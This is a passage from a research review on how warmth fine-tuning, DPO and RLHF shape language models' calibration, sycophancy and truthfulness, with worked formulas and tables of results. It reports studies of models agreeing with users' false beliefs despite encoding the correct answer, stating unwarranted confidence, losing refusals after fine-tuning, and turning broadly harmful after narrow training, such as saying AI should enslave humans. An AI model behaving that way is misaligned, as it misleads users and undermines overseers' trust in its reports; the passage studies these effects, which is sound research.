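Ren and Sutherland then fine-tuned small Pythia and Qwen models (0.4 to 2.8 billion weights) on 5,000 examples and tracked the probabilities of various replies. SFT shifted probability towards the particular wording of the training replies. Those replies became steadily more likely, while ChatGPT's rephrasings, which meant much the same, became slightly more likely at first and then less likely.

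Training for tone could affect calibration if the favoured wording is more assured. Suppose a model answers "It's Canberra" half the time and "I think it's Canberra, but I'm not certain" the other half. After training on fluent, assured replies, it might give the first version nine times out of ten. Its answers would be just as accurate, but users would see much less doubt. Supervised fine-tuning would not prevent this, since a model that reproduces its training data perfectly also reproduces the lack of hedging.

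Training a model on one reply can change the probability of others, and style seems to strongly influence which ones. Ren and Sutherland found that learning one ChatGPT reply raised the probability of others whether or not they had similar meanings. *GradientSpace* (2025) found that similarity in meaning poorly predicted similarity in gradients across 500 pairs of texts in Llama 2 7B. Training on warm, true replies might therefore make warm, false replies more likely too. But GPT-4o wrote both the warm and the cold replies in the Oxford study, so a shared author can't explain why only the warm ones did harm.

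DPO can concentrate probability even more, because it also pushes rejected replies down. Suppose a model gives Canberra 60%, Sydney 30% and Melbourne 10%, and a training step pushes down only Melbourne. In the standard calculation, the scores of the other answers rise in proportion to their current probabilities. With a step size of 1, the three scores change by +0.6, +0.3 and −0.9, and the probabilities become 71%, 26% and 3%. Canberra gains 11 points and Sydney loses 4, although the training data contained no preference about either. If Sydney had started as the most likely answer, the wrong answer would have gained instead.

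During DPO, every type of reply Ren and Sutherland tracked became less likely, including the preferred ones, while the log-probability of the model's own top choices, summed over a reply, rose from −113 to −63. They call this the squeezing effect. It is strongest when the rejected reply is already unlikely. To test this, they trained a model on both the rejected and preferred replies before DPO, and the effect became weaker. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the effect to directions in which the loss curves sharply.

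Maiya and colleagues used DPO for character training, but the rejected answers were the model's own, so it was already fairly likely to produce them. Squeezing should therefore have been weak, at least at the start of training.

These results don't measure calibration directly. Ren and Sutherland tracked the probabilities of whole replies, and the probability of a sentence's wording can rise without an increase in the model's confidence in the fact it states. They also didn't check whether the replies were true.

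### Measured conflicts between gradients

The clearest measurements concern safety. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the gradient of a user's fine-tuning task with that of a safety objective. The cosine between them was 0.02 when the user's data was harmless, −0.05 when a quarter of it was harmful, and −0.16 when all of it was. Harmless data produced no conflict, so two training goals do not necessarily conflict. *NeuronGuard* (2026), another study of safety during fine-tuning, reports negative dot products in a large fraction of steps.

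Yi and colleagues also used projection to remove the conflict. With 25% harmful data, their model gave unsafe responses to 4.2% of harmful test prompts, compared with 53.8% after plain SFT, and was almost as accurate on the user's task. But they had added a KL penalty based on 100 safety examples, so the improvement can't be attributed to projection alone.

A cosine of −0.16 is larger than it looks, because gradients in language models have millions or billions of entries, and unrelated lists of that length have cosines extremely close to zero. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) found cosines of about 0.006 even where a real relationship existed. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) found a much higher average, 0.54, between gradients for the same tasks in differently worded prompts, using a Llama model with 1 billion weights. Different skills can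 have nearly independent gradients. *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (2026) found that the gradients for reasoning and for using tools were almost at right angles.

Some studies do include a factual objective. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) computed gradients on small sets of general data, including data on truthfulness, and removed those directions from each safety update. Their average gain across safety, truthfulness, helpfulness and robustness tests rose from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. This suggests that conflict between objectives had been doing harm, though an average over so many tests doesn't isolate the effect on truthfulness. Sun and colleagues describe interference as one of several causes, along with the choice of data and the optimiser settings.

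*The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) found a conflict in the other direction, where training for truthfulness weakened a model's refusals of harmful requests. It attributes this to parts of the model that handle both truthfulness and refusal.

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective*, come closer to the problem of pleasing users. They trained Qwen3 8B to pick out and explain technical terms on shopping pages, with rewards for accuracy and completeness as well as for clicks and likes, though clicks don't measure tone. Their method projects the user-preference gradients away from the accuracy and completeness gradients. They report 73.4% accuracy, 2.92% better than ordinary GRPO. They also smoothed the rewards and limited the size of some updates, so it is unclear how much the projection contributed.

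Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025) come closest to comparing tone with truth in *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*. They had a model write texts in response to instructions such as "write an enthusiastic article". They then calculated how changing the internal representation of a plain prompt would make the same text more likely, and averaged this gradient over 100 prompts. In Llama 3 8B, the gradients for "enthusiastic" and "dishonest" were very similar. When they asked the model for enthusiastic writing, a judge rated the result more dishonest than plain writing 97% of the time.

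The gradients were generally useful predictors. Of the surprising pairs they flagged in Llama 3, 23% held up in more than 90% of trials, compared with none in a baseline that ignored gradients. But the 97% is a comparison with plain writing, not a rate of false statements, and an article that exaggerates might count as dishonest without getting a fact wrong. Jones and colleagues also took gradients with respect to the prompt and did no fine-tuning. Their result shows that an upbeat style and dishonesty can be close together inside a model, which makes a conflict between the weight gradients plausible but doesn't demonstrate one.

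### Why the dot product can mislead

The first-order formula holds only for short steps. A better approximation adds a term for curvature, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the truth loss:

$$\Delta L_{\text{truth}} \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{tone}} \cdot g_{\text{truth}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g_{\text{tone}}^\top H\, g_{\text{tone}}$$

If the curvature in the two-weight example is 1 in every direction, the original step raises the truth loss by 0.15 instead of 0.1. The projected step, which was supposed to leave the truth loss unchanged, raises it by about 0.05. The problem is worst for a model that is already as truthful as small changes can make it. Its truth gradient is zero, so there is no gradient conflict to detect, but almost any step will make the model less truthful.

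This may help explain a result in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), a study of models that stop refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data. Reducing gradient conflict lessened the loss of safety but did not prevent it, because general drift in the weights was enough to cause it. If truthfulness behaves the same way, a model trained for warmth could lose accuracy even without gradient conflict.

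The dot product also depends on when and where researchers measure it. Each step uses a small batch of examples, and another batch may give a different sign. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025), the alignment between gradients changed over the course of DPO training, so a measurement at the start is a poor guide to the alignment at the end. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) measures conflict separately in each attention head, a small component that passes information between tokens. A single figure for the whole network can hide strong conflict in a few heads.

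The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also affects the truth loss. Most language-model training uses a version of Adam, which divides each weight's change by the recent size of its gradient. On the first step, this leaves only the gradient's signs. In the example, Adam would turn the tone gradient (3, 1) into a step of −0.1 for both weights, and the truth loss would *fall* by 0.1. The projected gradient (2.8, 1.4) has the same signs, so projection wouldn't change that step. Adam's later steps are more complicated, but they can still change the truth loss even when the projected gradient's dot product with the truth gradient is zero.

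The optimiser can greatly affect how much a model forgets during training. *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) tested eight settings with models from 160 million to 12 billion weights. In the seven where training was stable, changing one line of the optimiser removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting without reducing what the models learned. The forgetting was concentrated in the output vectors of tokens that rarely appeared in the new data. Friendly chat logs presumably contain few rare names and technical terms, so warmth fine-tuning could cause similar forgetting, but the paper did not study tone.

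Even removing the direction that appears responsible may not help. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studied models that become broadly harmful after training on a narrow harmful task. Removing a set of persona-related directions from the weight gradients barely changed the rate of harmful behaviour, which was 26.7% without the removal and 26.6% with it. Removing the same directions from the model's internal activations did prevent the behaviour, but the two experiments trained different parts of the network.

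## Why might a warm voice bring agreement with false claims?

A warm model's extra errors may be damage from forgetting or gradient interference, but the model may instead be imitating friendly people, who often let mistakes pass. This hypothesis motivated the experiments of Ibrahim and colleagues. They reasoned that warm language in human text tends to appear with accommodation, which means going along with what the other person thinks or feels. A model trained to use more warm language would then also accommodate more, even if no training example rewarded accommodation.

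Suppose 60% of warm replies to a mistaken person agree with the mistake, compared with 30% of cooler replies. A model that has learned these habits and sounds warm half the time will agree with 45% of mistakes. If fine-tuning makes it sound warm 90% of the time and changes nothing else, the figure rises to 57%.

### Politeness and white lies

The hypothesis draws on research into politeness. In Brown and Levinson's theory, people want others to appreciate and accept their self-image, so polite speakers avoid contradicting their listeners. White lies also protect a listener's self-image, and people learn to tell them early. *Prosocial lie-telling in preschoolers* describes an experiment in which children as young as three saw an adult with a red mark on the face and said the adult looked good for a picture.

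People also adjust their honesty to the listener. *I Like the Food You Made!*, a study of feedback on a failed dish, found that people were most likely to give overly positive comments when the cook wanted to excel and handled failure badly. Similarly, the Oxford study found the widest gap between warm and original models when the user was sad.

Ibrahim and colleagues name three people with whom it is hard to be blunt: a struggling friend, a powerful boss and someone whose livelihood depends on the answer. Only the struggling friend has a clear match in their results. Adding a sentence about the stakes left the gap almost unchanged, at 7.42 points compared with 7.43 without it. Sentences about the user's relationship with the model narrowed the gap slightly, to 6.55 points on average.

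### How this differs from forgetting

Under the co-occurrence hypothesis, a model trained for warmth still retains the fact but is more likely to give a reply that avoids contradicting the user. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found this pattern in models trained with RLHF, which often encoded the correct answer internally but agreed with the user anyway. If warmth training had instead erased the fact, the model couldn't give the right answer however the user asked.

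The table compares each account's predictions with the Oxford results. A neutral benchmark here is a test such as MMLU, which has no user to please.

| | Plain question | User states a false belief | Neutral benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts erased | More errors | More errors, by a similar amount | Lower score |
| Recall fails in free text | More errors | More errors, by a similar amount | Little change |
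| Warmth brings accommodation | Little change | Many more errors | Little change |
| Oxford warm models | 7.43 points more errors | 11 points more errors | Little change in four of five models |

None of the accounts explains all three results. Accommodation can explain why the gap was wider when the user stated a false belief, but not why there was a 7.43-point gap when the user didn't.

This explanation better accounts for the effects of warm system prompts, which can't erase anything the model has learned. In both Llama 70B and Qwen 32B, such prompts did the most harm when the user stated a false belief.

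### Traits as directions inside a model

If warmth and accommodation go together in a model's behaviour, they may also be linked inside the model. At each layer, the network represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. To find the direction that corresponds to a trait, researchers average the activations for text that shows the trait, average them for text that doesn't, and subtract:

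$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{with}} - \bar{a}_{\text{without}}$$

They can then steer the model, which means adding a multiple of $v$ to its activations while it writes. If adding the sycophancy direction makes the model more sycophantic, the direction has a causal effect on behaviour.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues automated this at Anthropic in *Persona vectors* (2025). Their method generates contrasting responses from a written description of a trait, filters them and extracts the direction. According to Kelkar and colleagues, Chen's team used it to monitor and control traits such as sycophancy.

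Directions give the co-occurrence hypothesis a geometric form. If the warmth and sycophancy directions both have length 1 and the angle between them is $\theta$, a step of size $\alpha$ towards warmth also moves the activations towards sycophancy by

$$\alpha \cos\theta$$

A step along the warmth direction also moves a model half as far along the sycophancy direction if the cosine between the two is 0.5, and not at all if the cosine is zero.

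Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, found that the directions for warmth and agreement overlap in Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 model. They told other language models to write each reply in five tones, from very cold to very warm, while keeping the facts, certainty and degree of agreement the same. If the models followed those instructions, the overlap isn't just a result of the warmer replies agreeing more.

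They then steered the model and tested it on questions with two possible answers, one of which showed the trait. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model favoured that answer.

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both at once | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, after removing the overlap | 51.5 | 43.0 |

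Steering the model to be less sycophantic also made it much colder, but steering it to be warmer did not make it more sycophantic. The second result is the one that matters for warmth training, but it is a weak test because the model was already sycophantic on 85% of the questions and its warmth rose by only 4.5 points. Steering the model to be colder would be more informative, because its sycophancy would have room to fall.

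The overlap also varies between models. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) found that the directions for warmth and for compliance with harmful requests were closely aligned in one model but almost unrelated in three others.

Two traits can be linked in practice even when their directions overlap only slightly. Kelkar and colleagues steered Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B with directions for ordinary roles, which other researchers had extracted without any data on sycophancy. The directions for Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a purpose-built direction in Gemma and 98% as much in Qwen. Yet all the role directions were nearly at right angles to the purpose-built one (absolute cosines below 0.17). Some of Qwen's improvement may not be specific to these roles, since random directions also reduced its sycophancy.

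The experiments also included three accommodating roles: Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator. If an accommodating character makes a model more likely to agree, these roles should have raised sycophancy. In Gemma, their effects were tiny and inconsistent. Qwen wasn't a fair test because it already agreed with the user 84% of the time, and one of the roles left it just repeating itself.

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) compared the directions for seven traits in several models. The directions for sycophancy, confidence and power-seeking tended to point the same way, and against that for honesty. A model that drifts towards sycophancy might therefore also start to sound more certain. The seven traits did not include warmth, though.

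### How narrow training changes a whole character

Steering shows what happens when someone pushes a model in a chosen direction, but not which way ordinary fine-tuning moves it. Training can change a model's behavior far beyond what the training examples cover. The best-known evidence is *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), in which some models fine-tuned to write insecure code then said, in conversations unrelated to code, that AI should enslave humans.

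*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, investigated why training GPT-4o on bad code or bad advice led to harmful behaviour. The researchers compared the model's features before and after this training, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, each with its own direction. The feature that controlled the harmful behaviour most strongly was one they called the "toxic persona", which activates on text by morally questionable characters.

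One explanation is that a model learns many characters in pretraining, including bad ones. Training it on bad advice about cars strengthens a bad character, because this makes the advice more likely and so reduces the training error. That character also behaves badly on other subjects, so the model does too.

The same reasoning could apply to warmth. Fine-tuning could make warm replies more likely by strengthening the character of a kind friend, who may be reluctant to correct people. But the harmful training examples were wrong or dangerous in content, while the warm ones were supposed to differ only in tone. Models that Wang and colleagues trained on correct advice didn't turn harmful.

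Their results on individual features are closer to the question of style. Steering towards the toxic persona led GPT-4o to recommend more illegal acts but not to make more factual errors. Steering towards a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. So strengthening a tone can make a model less accurate, although sarcasm is unusual because it often involves saying false things.

The harmful behaviour was also easy to reverse. Another 35 training steps on secure code, with four examples per step, nearly eliminated it, and so did 35 steps on correct health advice. The model can't have relearned much in so few steps, so the earlier fine-tuning had probably changed its persona rather than erased its knowledge. The same could be true of a warm model that agrees with false claims.

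Some evidence suggests that these characters come from human writing. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text related to the features behind harmful behaviour in four open models, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Supporting the co-occurrence hypothesis would take a similar search showing that the text behind a model's warmth is also text in which people let errors pass, but no one seems to have published one.

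### Agreeable personas in 13 models

*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) directly tested whether models agree more when they play agreeable characters. The researchers wrote 275 personas, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and prompted 13 open models with 0.6 to 20 billion weights to play each one. They measured agreeableness by having each model answer a 40-item personality questionnaire as each persona. The models then responded to 4,950 opinions, typically followed by "Don't you agree?"

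In nine of the models, more agreeable personas agreed with the user more often. The correlations ranged from 0.22 in MiniCPM4 8B to 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B. (The abstract also gives an effect size of 2.33, but the largest in the paper's tables is 1.28.)

The table shows the four models that did not fit.

| Model | Correlation | Average agreement across personas | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
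| Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.005 | 100% | 0 points |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.20 | 59% | 15 points |
| Yi 6B | −0.29 | 54% | 3 points |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −0.48 | 40% | 3 points |

These exceptions are weaker evidence against the link than they seem. Qwen agreed with everything, so its agreement could not be correlated with agreeableness. Gemma and Yi gave most personas similar agreeableness scores, so they may not have distinguished the personas well. GPT-OSS did distinguish them, but a persona one standard deviation more agreeable agreed only about 1.4 points less often. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same difference went with about 7 points more agreement.

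The results without a persona are a bigger problem for the co-occurrence hypothesis. Nicer personas tended to agree with the user more, but in all nine models that fit this pattern, the average persona agreed less than the plain assistant did. Llama 3.1 8B agreed 36% of the time as a plain assistant and 5% on average with a persona, and nearly every persona, including the agreeable ones, agreed much less often than the plain assistant.

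The correlation also doesn't show that warmth causes agreement. A quarter of the questionnaire measures cooperation, which includes a preference for avoiding conflict, so a persona described as argumentative scores low on agreeableness and can also be expected to disagree more. A test of warmth itself would need personas that differ in kindness but are equally willing to disagree.

A prompted persona also differs from a trained one. When prompted, the model reads a description of a character and acts it out. Ibrahim and colleagues instead changed the model's weights to alter how it speaks, while it remained an ordinary assistant. Shah and colleagues used only opinions, so they measured agreement rather than errors.

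### Does sycophancy spread from one subject to another?

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models from different families on answers that showed one trait in one subject, then measured how often the trait appeared in other subjects. The traits were unsafe advice, taught with questions about medicine or extreme sports, and sycophancy, taught with questions about law or medicine.

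They repeated this with many training settings and found that the rates in two subjects followed roughly a straight line after a probit transform:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

$p_{\text{trained}}$ is the rate at which the trait appears in the subject the model trained on, and $p_{\text{new}}$ is its rate in another subject. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ stretches out rates near 0% and 100%, turning 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2. For example, if $\alpha$ were −1 and $\beta$ were 0.8, a model that gave unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions would give them to about 42% of questions in the new subject.

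With all five models pooled, the line accounted for at least 90% of the variation in each of the 14 main pairs of subjects. Predicting results for a model left out of the fit was harder, with a median $R^2$ of 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice.

Sycophancy spread almost completely to new topics, with $p_{\text{new}} \approx p_{\text{trained}}$, so a model that flattered users in 60% of legal answers also flattered them in roughly 60% of answers about sport or finance. Training only the last three layers made unsafe advice spread less than training only the first three did, but sycophancy showed no such difference.

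However, these models learned sycophancy from sycophantic answers, so the study shows one trait spreading across subjects. The co-occurrence hypothesis is that learning one trait brings another with it. The result would still matter if some warm rewrites had softened a correction into agreement, because a habit learned from a few kinds of conversation could appear in all kinds. The Oxford team's small check of the rewrites could have missed such cases.

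### Errors when there is nothing to agree with

The simplest objection to the co-occurrence hypothesis is that warm models also made more errors when the user stated no belief. A warm model might still go along with a misconception contained in a TruthfulQA or Disinfo question, but errors also rose on TriviaQA and, most of all, on MedQA.

The hypothesis could be broader, because warm human writing may come more often from friends chatting than from reference books, and friends are less careful about facts. A model that moved towards that character might become less accurate on every question it answered in conversation, while its multiple-choice scores stayed the same. This explanation fits the Oxford results better than accommodation alone, but so does failed recall, and no published experiment distinguishes the broader hypothesis from failed recall.

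If warmth and agreement varied along a single dimension, training a model to be colder should make it agree with fewer false beliefs. The evidence for this is mixed. Llama 70B made fewer errors after cold training, but Qwen 32B barely changed, even when the user stated a false belief.

The neutral control of Shi and colleagues also counts against the hypothesis. Before tuning, Qwen3 8B resisted the user's opinion on 6.4% of the sycophancy questions. That fell to 4.4% after warm tuning and 4.1% after neutral tuning, so the warm wording added nothing to the drop. This is weak evidence, though, because the model rarely resisted even before tuning.

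## Does training on human approval reward unwarranted confidence?

Training on human approval can make a model sound more certain than it should. Raters tend to score hedged answers lower, reward models learn to penalize hedging even more, and models trained against those rewards hedge less. Human preference is only part of the cause, because reinforcement learning can turn a slight preference into near-certainty, and some versions produce overconfidence without any human raters.

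Training on human approval may also teach a model to agree with users, which is a separate problem from unwarranted confidence. Researchers disagree about how much the raters are to blame for this agreement.

### How a dislike of hedging reaches the model

Raters notice an answer's tone immediately, but checking its facts takes work. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers mark errors in answers that models wrote under different instructions, such as to be authoritative or to be cautious and uncertain. The researchers then checked a sample themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the cautious answers contained fewer.

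*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) traced the bias from raters to finished models. In four preference datasets, expressions of doubt such as "maybe it's" appeared in 5.0% of rejected texts and 4.5% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so the raters mildly disliked doubt but did not favor certainty.

A public reward model trained on these datasets had a much stronger bias. On questions about capital cities, its average score was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for expressions of certainty and −1.86 for expressions of doubt. Under the standard formula for preferences, the 5.89-point gap between plain and doubtful replies means that a rater would pick the plain one 99.7% of the time, far more often than the raters actually did. The test was artificial, though, because the replies seem to have been only openings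 such as "I think it's", with no answer after them.

Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-3: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with RLHF. The first two expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the RLHF version expressed certainty more often. OpenAI may have changed other things between these releases, so we can't attribute the difference to the reward model alone.

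A model that stops hedging sounds confident to its users, which is enough to mislead them. In a small experiment with 25 participants, people relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as they relied on statements with phrases such as "I'm certain it's".

Some of the raters' dislike of doubt may be reasonable. When Zhou and colleagues asked models to express their certainty on MMLU questions, answers expressing doubt were right 32% of the time and answers expressing certainty 53%. A rater who cared only about accuracy would therefore reject hedged answers more often. The problem arises when the reward model learns to penalise the hedge itself, because it will then score a wrong answer higher without a hedge than with one.

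A small amount of data may be enough to teach overconfidence. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) rewrote the responses to 5% of the prompts in a fine-tuning dataset to sound overconfident, and did something similar to 5% of the preference data. Llama 3.1 8B learned the trait. The researchers measured how often responses sounded overconfident, not whether confidence matched accuracy.

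### Reward models favour a high number

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, were apparently the first to show that the bias extends to confidence stated as a number. They took pairs of responses from a standard test of reward models, in which one response is known to be better, and added a random confidence score, such as "Confidence: 9", to each. When they gave a reward model two copies of the same response, one with a confidence score of 7 to 10 and the other with a score of 0 to 3, it consistently rated the more confident copy higher, whether the response was good or bad.

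They then proposed two corrections to proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm most associated with RLHF. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. Each chosen response $y_c$ and each rejected response $y_r$ appears once with high confidence $h$ and once with low confidence $l$, and the reward model $R$ minimises

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\bigr)$$

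where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the preference formula. The reward model learns to prefer high confidence on chosen responses and low confidence on rejected ones. This needs no answer key, but it treats the raters' choice as the truth. If raters chose an assertive wrong answer, the corrected reward model learns that high confidence suits it.

The second correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores. It removes the confidence statement, scores the bare response as $\hat r$, and compares this with a running average of recent scores, $\bar r$. If $s$ is the stated confidence between 0 and 1, the final reward is

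$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

For example, suppose the running average is 1.0. A response that scores 1.5 gets 1.9 if the model stated 90% confidence and 1.1 if it stated 10%. A response that scores 0.5 gets 0.1 at 90% confidence and 0.9 at 10%.

The table gives the ECE of Llama 3 8B's stated confidence when it answered without reasoning first. In "PPO with requests", a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked the model to state its confidence, and the reward model was not corrected.

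| Test | Before RLHF | PPO | PPO with requests | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Object counting | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Professional subjects | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
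| Average | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO worsened calibration, but in this model it lowered ECE on four of the six tests. On those four tests, accuracy rose by 2.5 to 5.4 points, more than confidence did. In Mistral 7B, ECE rose on five of the six tests, but by at most 1.7 points.

The bias worsened calibration when the training prompts asked for a confidence score, because the reward model could then reward the score itself. For an overconfident model, accuracy plus ECE roughly equals average confidence. By that measure, Llama's confidence averaged about 94% before RLHF and almost 100% after PPO with these prompts. After PPO, it was close to 100% on every test, including a mathematics test on which the model got 90% of the answers wrong.

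Both corrections lowered ECE with little effect on accuracy, mostly by reducing the model's confidence on right and wrong answers alike. They did little to improve how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, that separation averaged 0.55 after ordinary PPO, 0.56 after PPO-M and 0.54 after PPO-C.

### What later work found

Other researchers, including Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, cite reward-model bias as a reason for overconfidence in tuned models. But later experiments suggest that tuning can produce overconfidence even without biased raters.

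*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares reward schemes for training models on mathematics problems. Rewarding only correct answers produced the most overconfidence. Two rewards based on the Brier score produced good calibration in Qwen 2.5 3B, and the pattern was similar in most other models and datasets.

The Brier score works because a model minimizes its expected penalty by stating its actual chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, the expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 70% confidence and 0.30 for stating 100%. PPO-C lacks this property because its reward is linear in the stated confidence $s$. The reward is always highest at 100% for a response likely to beat the average and at 0% for one that isn't. Only the other restraints on training keep the model away from those extremes.

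Even a Brier reward did not teach models to give low confidence to hard questions in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. The models put fewer than 5% of their responses below 50% confidence, and reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that a model produces. Training lowered ECE by moving responses between a few high values.

The training algorithm can also cause overconfidence by itself. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and usually divides their rewards by the group's standard deviation. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) tested the effect of this division on synthetic data with uncertain outcomes. All the algorithms reached 75.1% accuracy, but expected calibration error was 0.239 with standard GRPO and at most 0.005 without the division. At that accuracy, an error of 0.239 implies average confidence of about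 99%.

For example, suppose a model is trained with a Brier reward to predict an event that occurs 75% of the time, and its estimates cluster around 90%. Small differences between estimates change the reward a lot when the event doesn't occur and very little when it does. This imbalance should lower the estimates to 75%. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards removes the imbalance, so each outcome shifts the estimates by the same amount. Because the event occurs three times as often as it doesn't, the estimates then rise towards 100%.

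### Preference collapse

RLHF can also make a model overconfident when raters have no view about confidence at all. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) works out what happens when raters disagree about two responses. If a share $p(y)$ of them prefer response $y$, the best possible model under RLHF or DPO gives it a probability of

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\; p(y)^{1/\beta}$$

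where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer response A and that the original model gave A and B equal probability. At $\beta = 1$, the tuned model picks A 60% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of 1.5 to 1 rise to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, and the model picks A 98% of the time.

A stronger KL penalty doesn't fully solve the problem. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that the penalty carries over the original model's bias. If the original model gave A 90% and raters prefer A to B 60 to 40, then at $\beta = 1$ the tuned model gives A 93%, which is higher than both the original model's share and the raters'. If the original model never produced B, the tuned model won't either, however many raters prefer it. The paper calls this extreme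 case preference collapse.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, argue that a model that has learned to put nearly all its probability on one of two replies will also put nearly all of it on one of the options A to D in a factual question, whether or not that option is right. They measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.14 to 0.20 in four models after RLHF or DPO.

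That result fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, since the aligned models' overconfidence could have other causes. They also chose the four models for their poor calibration, and found that Meta's own release of Llama 3.1 8B was calibrated fairly well. This weakens their claim that the problem is universal.

An earlier study, *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023), found that instruction tuning significantly damaged calibration, but that three epochs of RLHF afterwards did little further damage. A model that is already overconfident may have less calibration to lose, and the strength of the KL penalty could also explain some of the disagreement between the studies.

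### Rewards for answering at all

A model can also learn to answer when it should say "I don't know." John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk at Berkeley that supervised fine-tuning can teach this by accident. The people who write example answers don't know which facts the model has learned. If they write a correct answer based on facts it hasn't learned, they train it to guess. They can also train it to withhold facts it has learned, by writing "I don't know" in response to a question it could answer.

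*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about benchmarks. Most give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore scores 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" always scores zero. A developer who selects models by these scores will favour those that guess.

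Human ratings create much the same incentive. When Hosking and colleagues analysed which errors lowered overall ratings, they found that refusing a reasonable request lowered them the most, far more than a factual error did.

A model that guesses and says it is 20% sure may be perfectly calibrated, so guessing isn't in itself overconfidence. But training that rewards answering and penalizes hedging teaches the model to state its guesses without qualification, and people read them as confident.

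### Do raters teach models to agree?

Training on human approval could also explain sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed Anthropic's public preference data and found that matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which response people chose. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a correct one.

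Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta revisited the question in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They argued that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy, so they used an AI judge to record how agreeable each response was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the more agreeable response was preferred, minus the percentage in which the less agreeable one was.

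| User's claim | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Factual and valid | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Moral or interpersonal and invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

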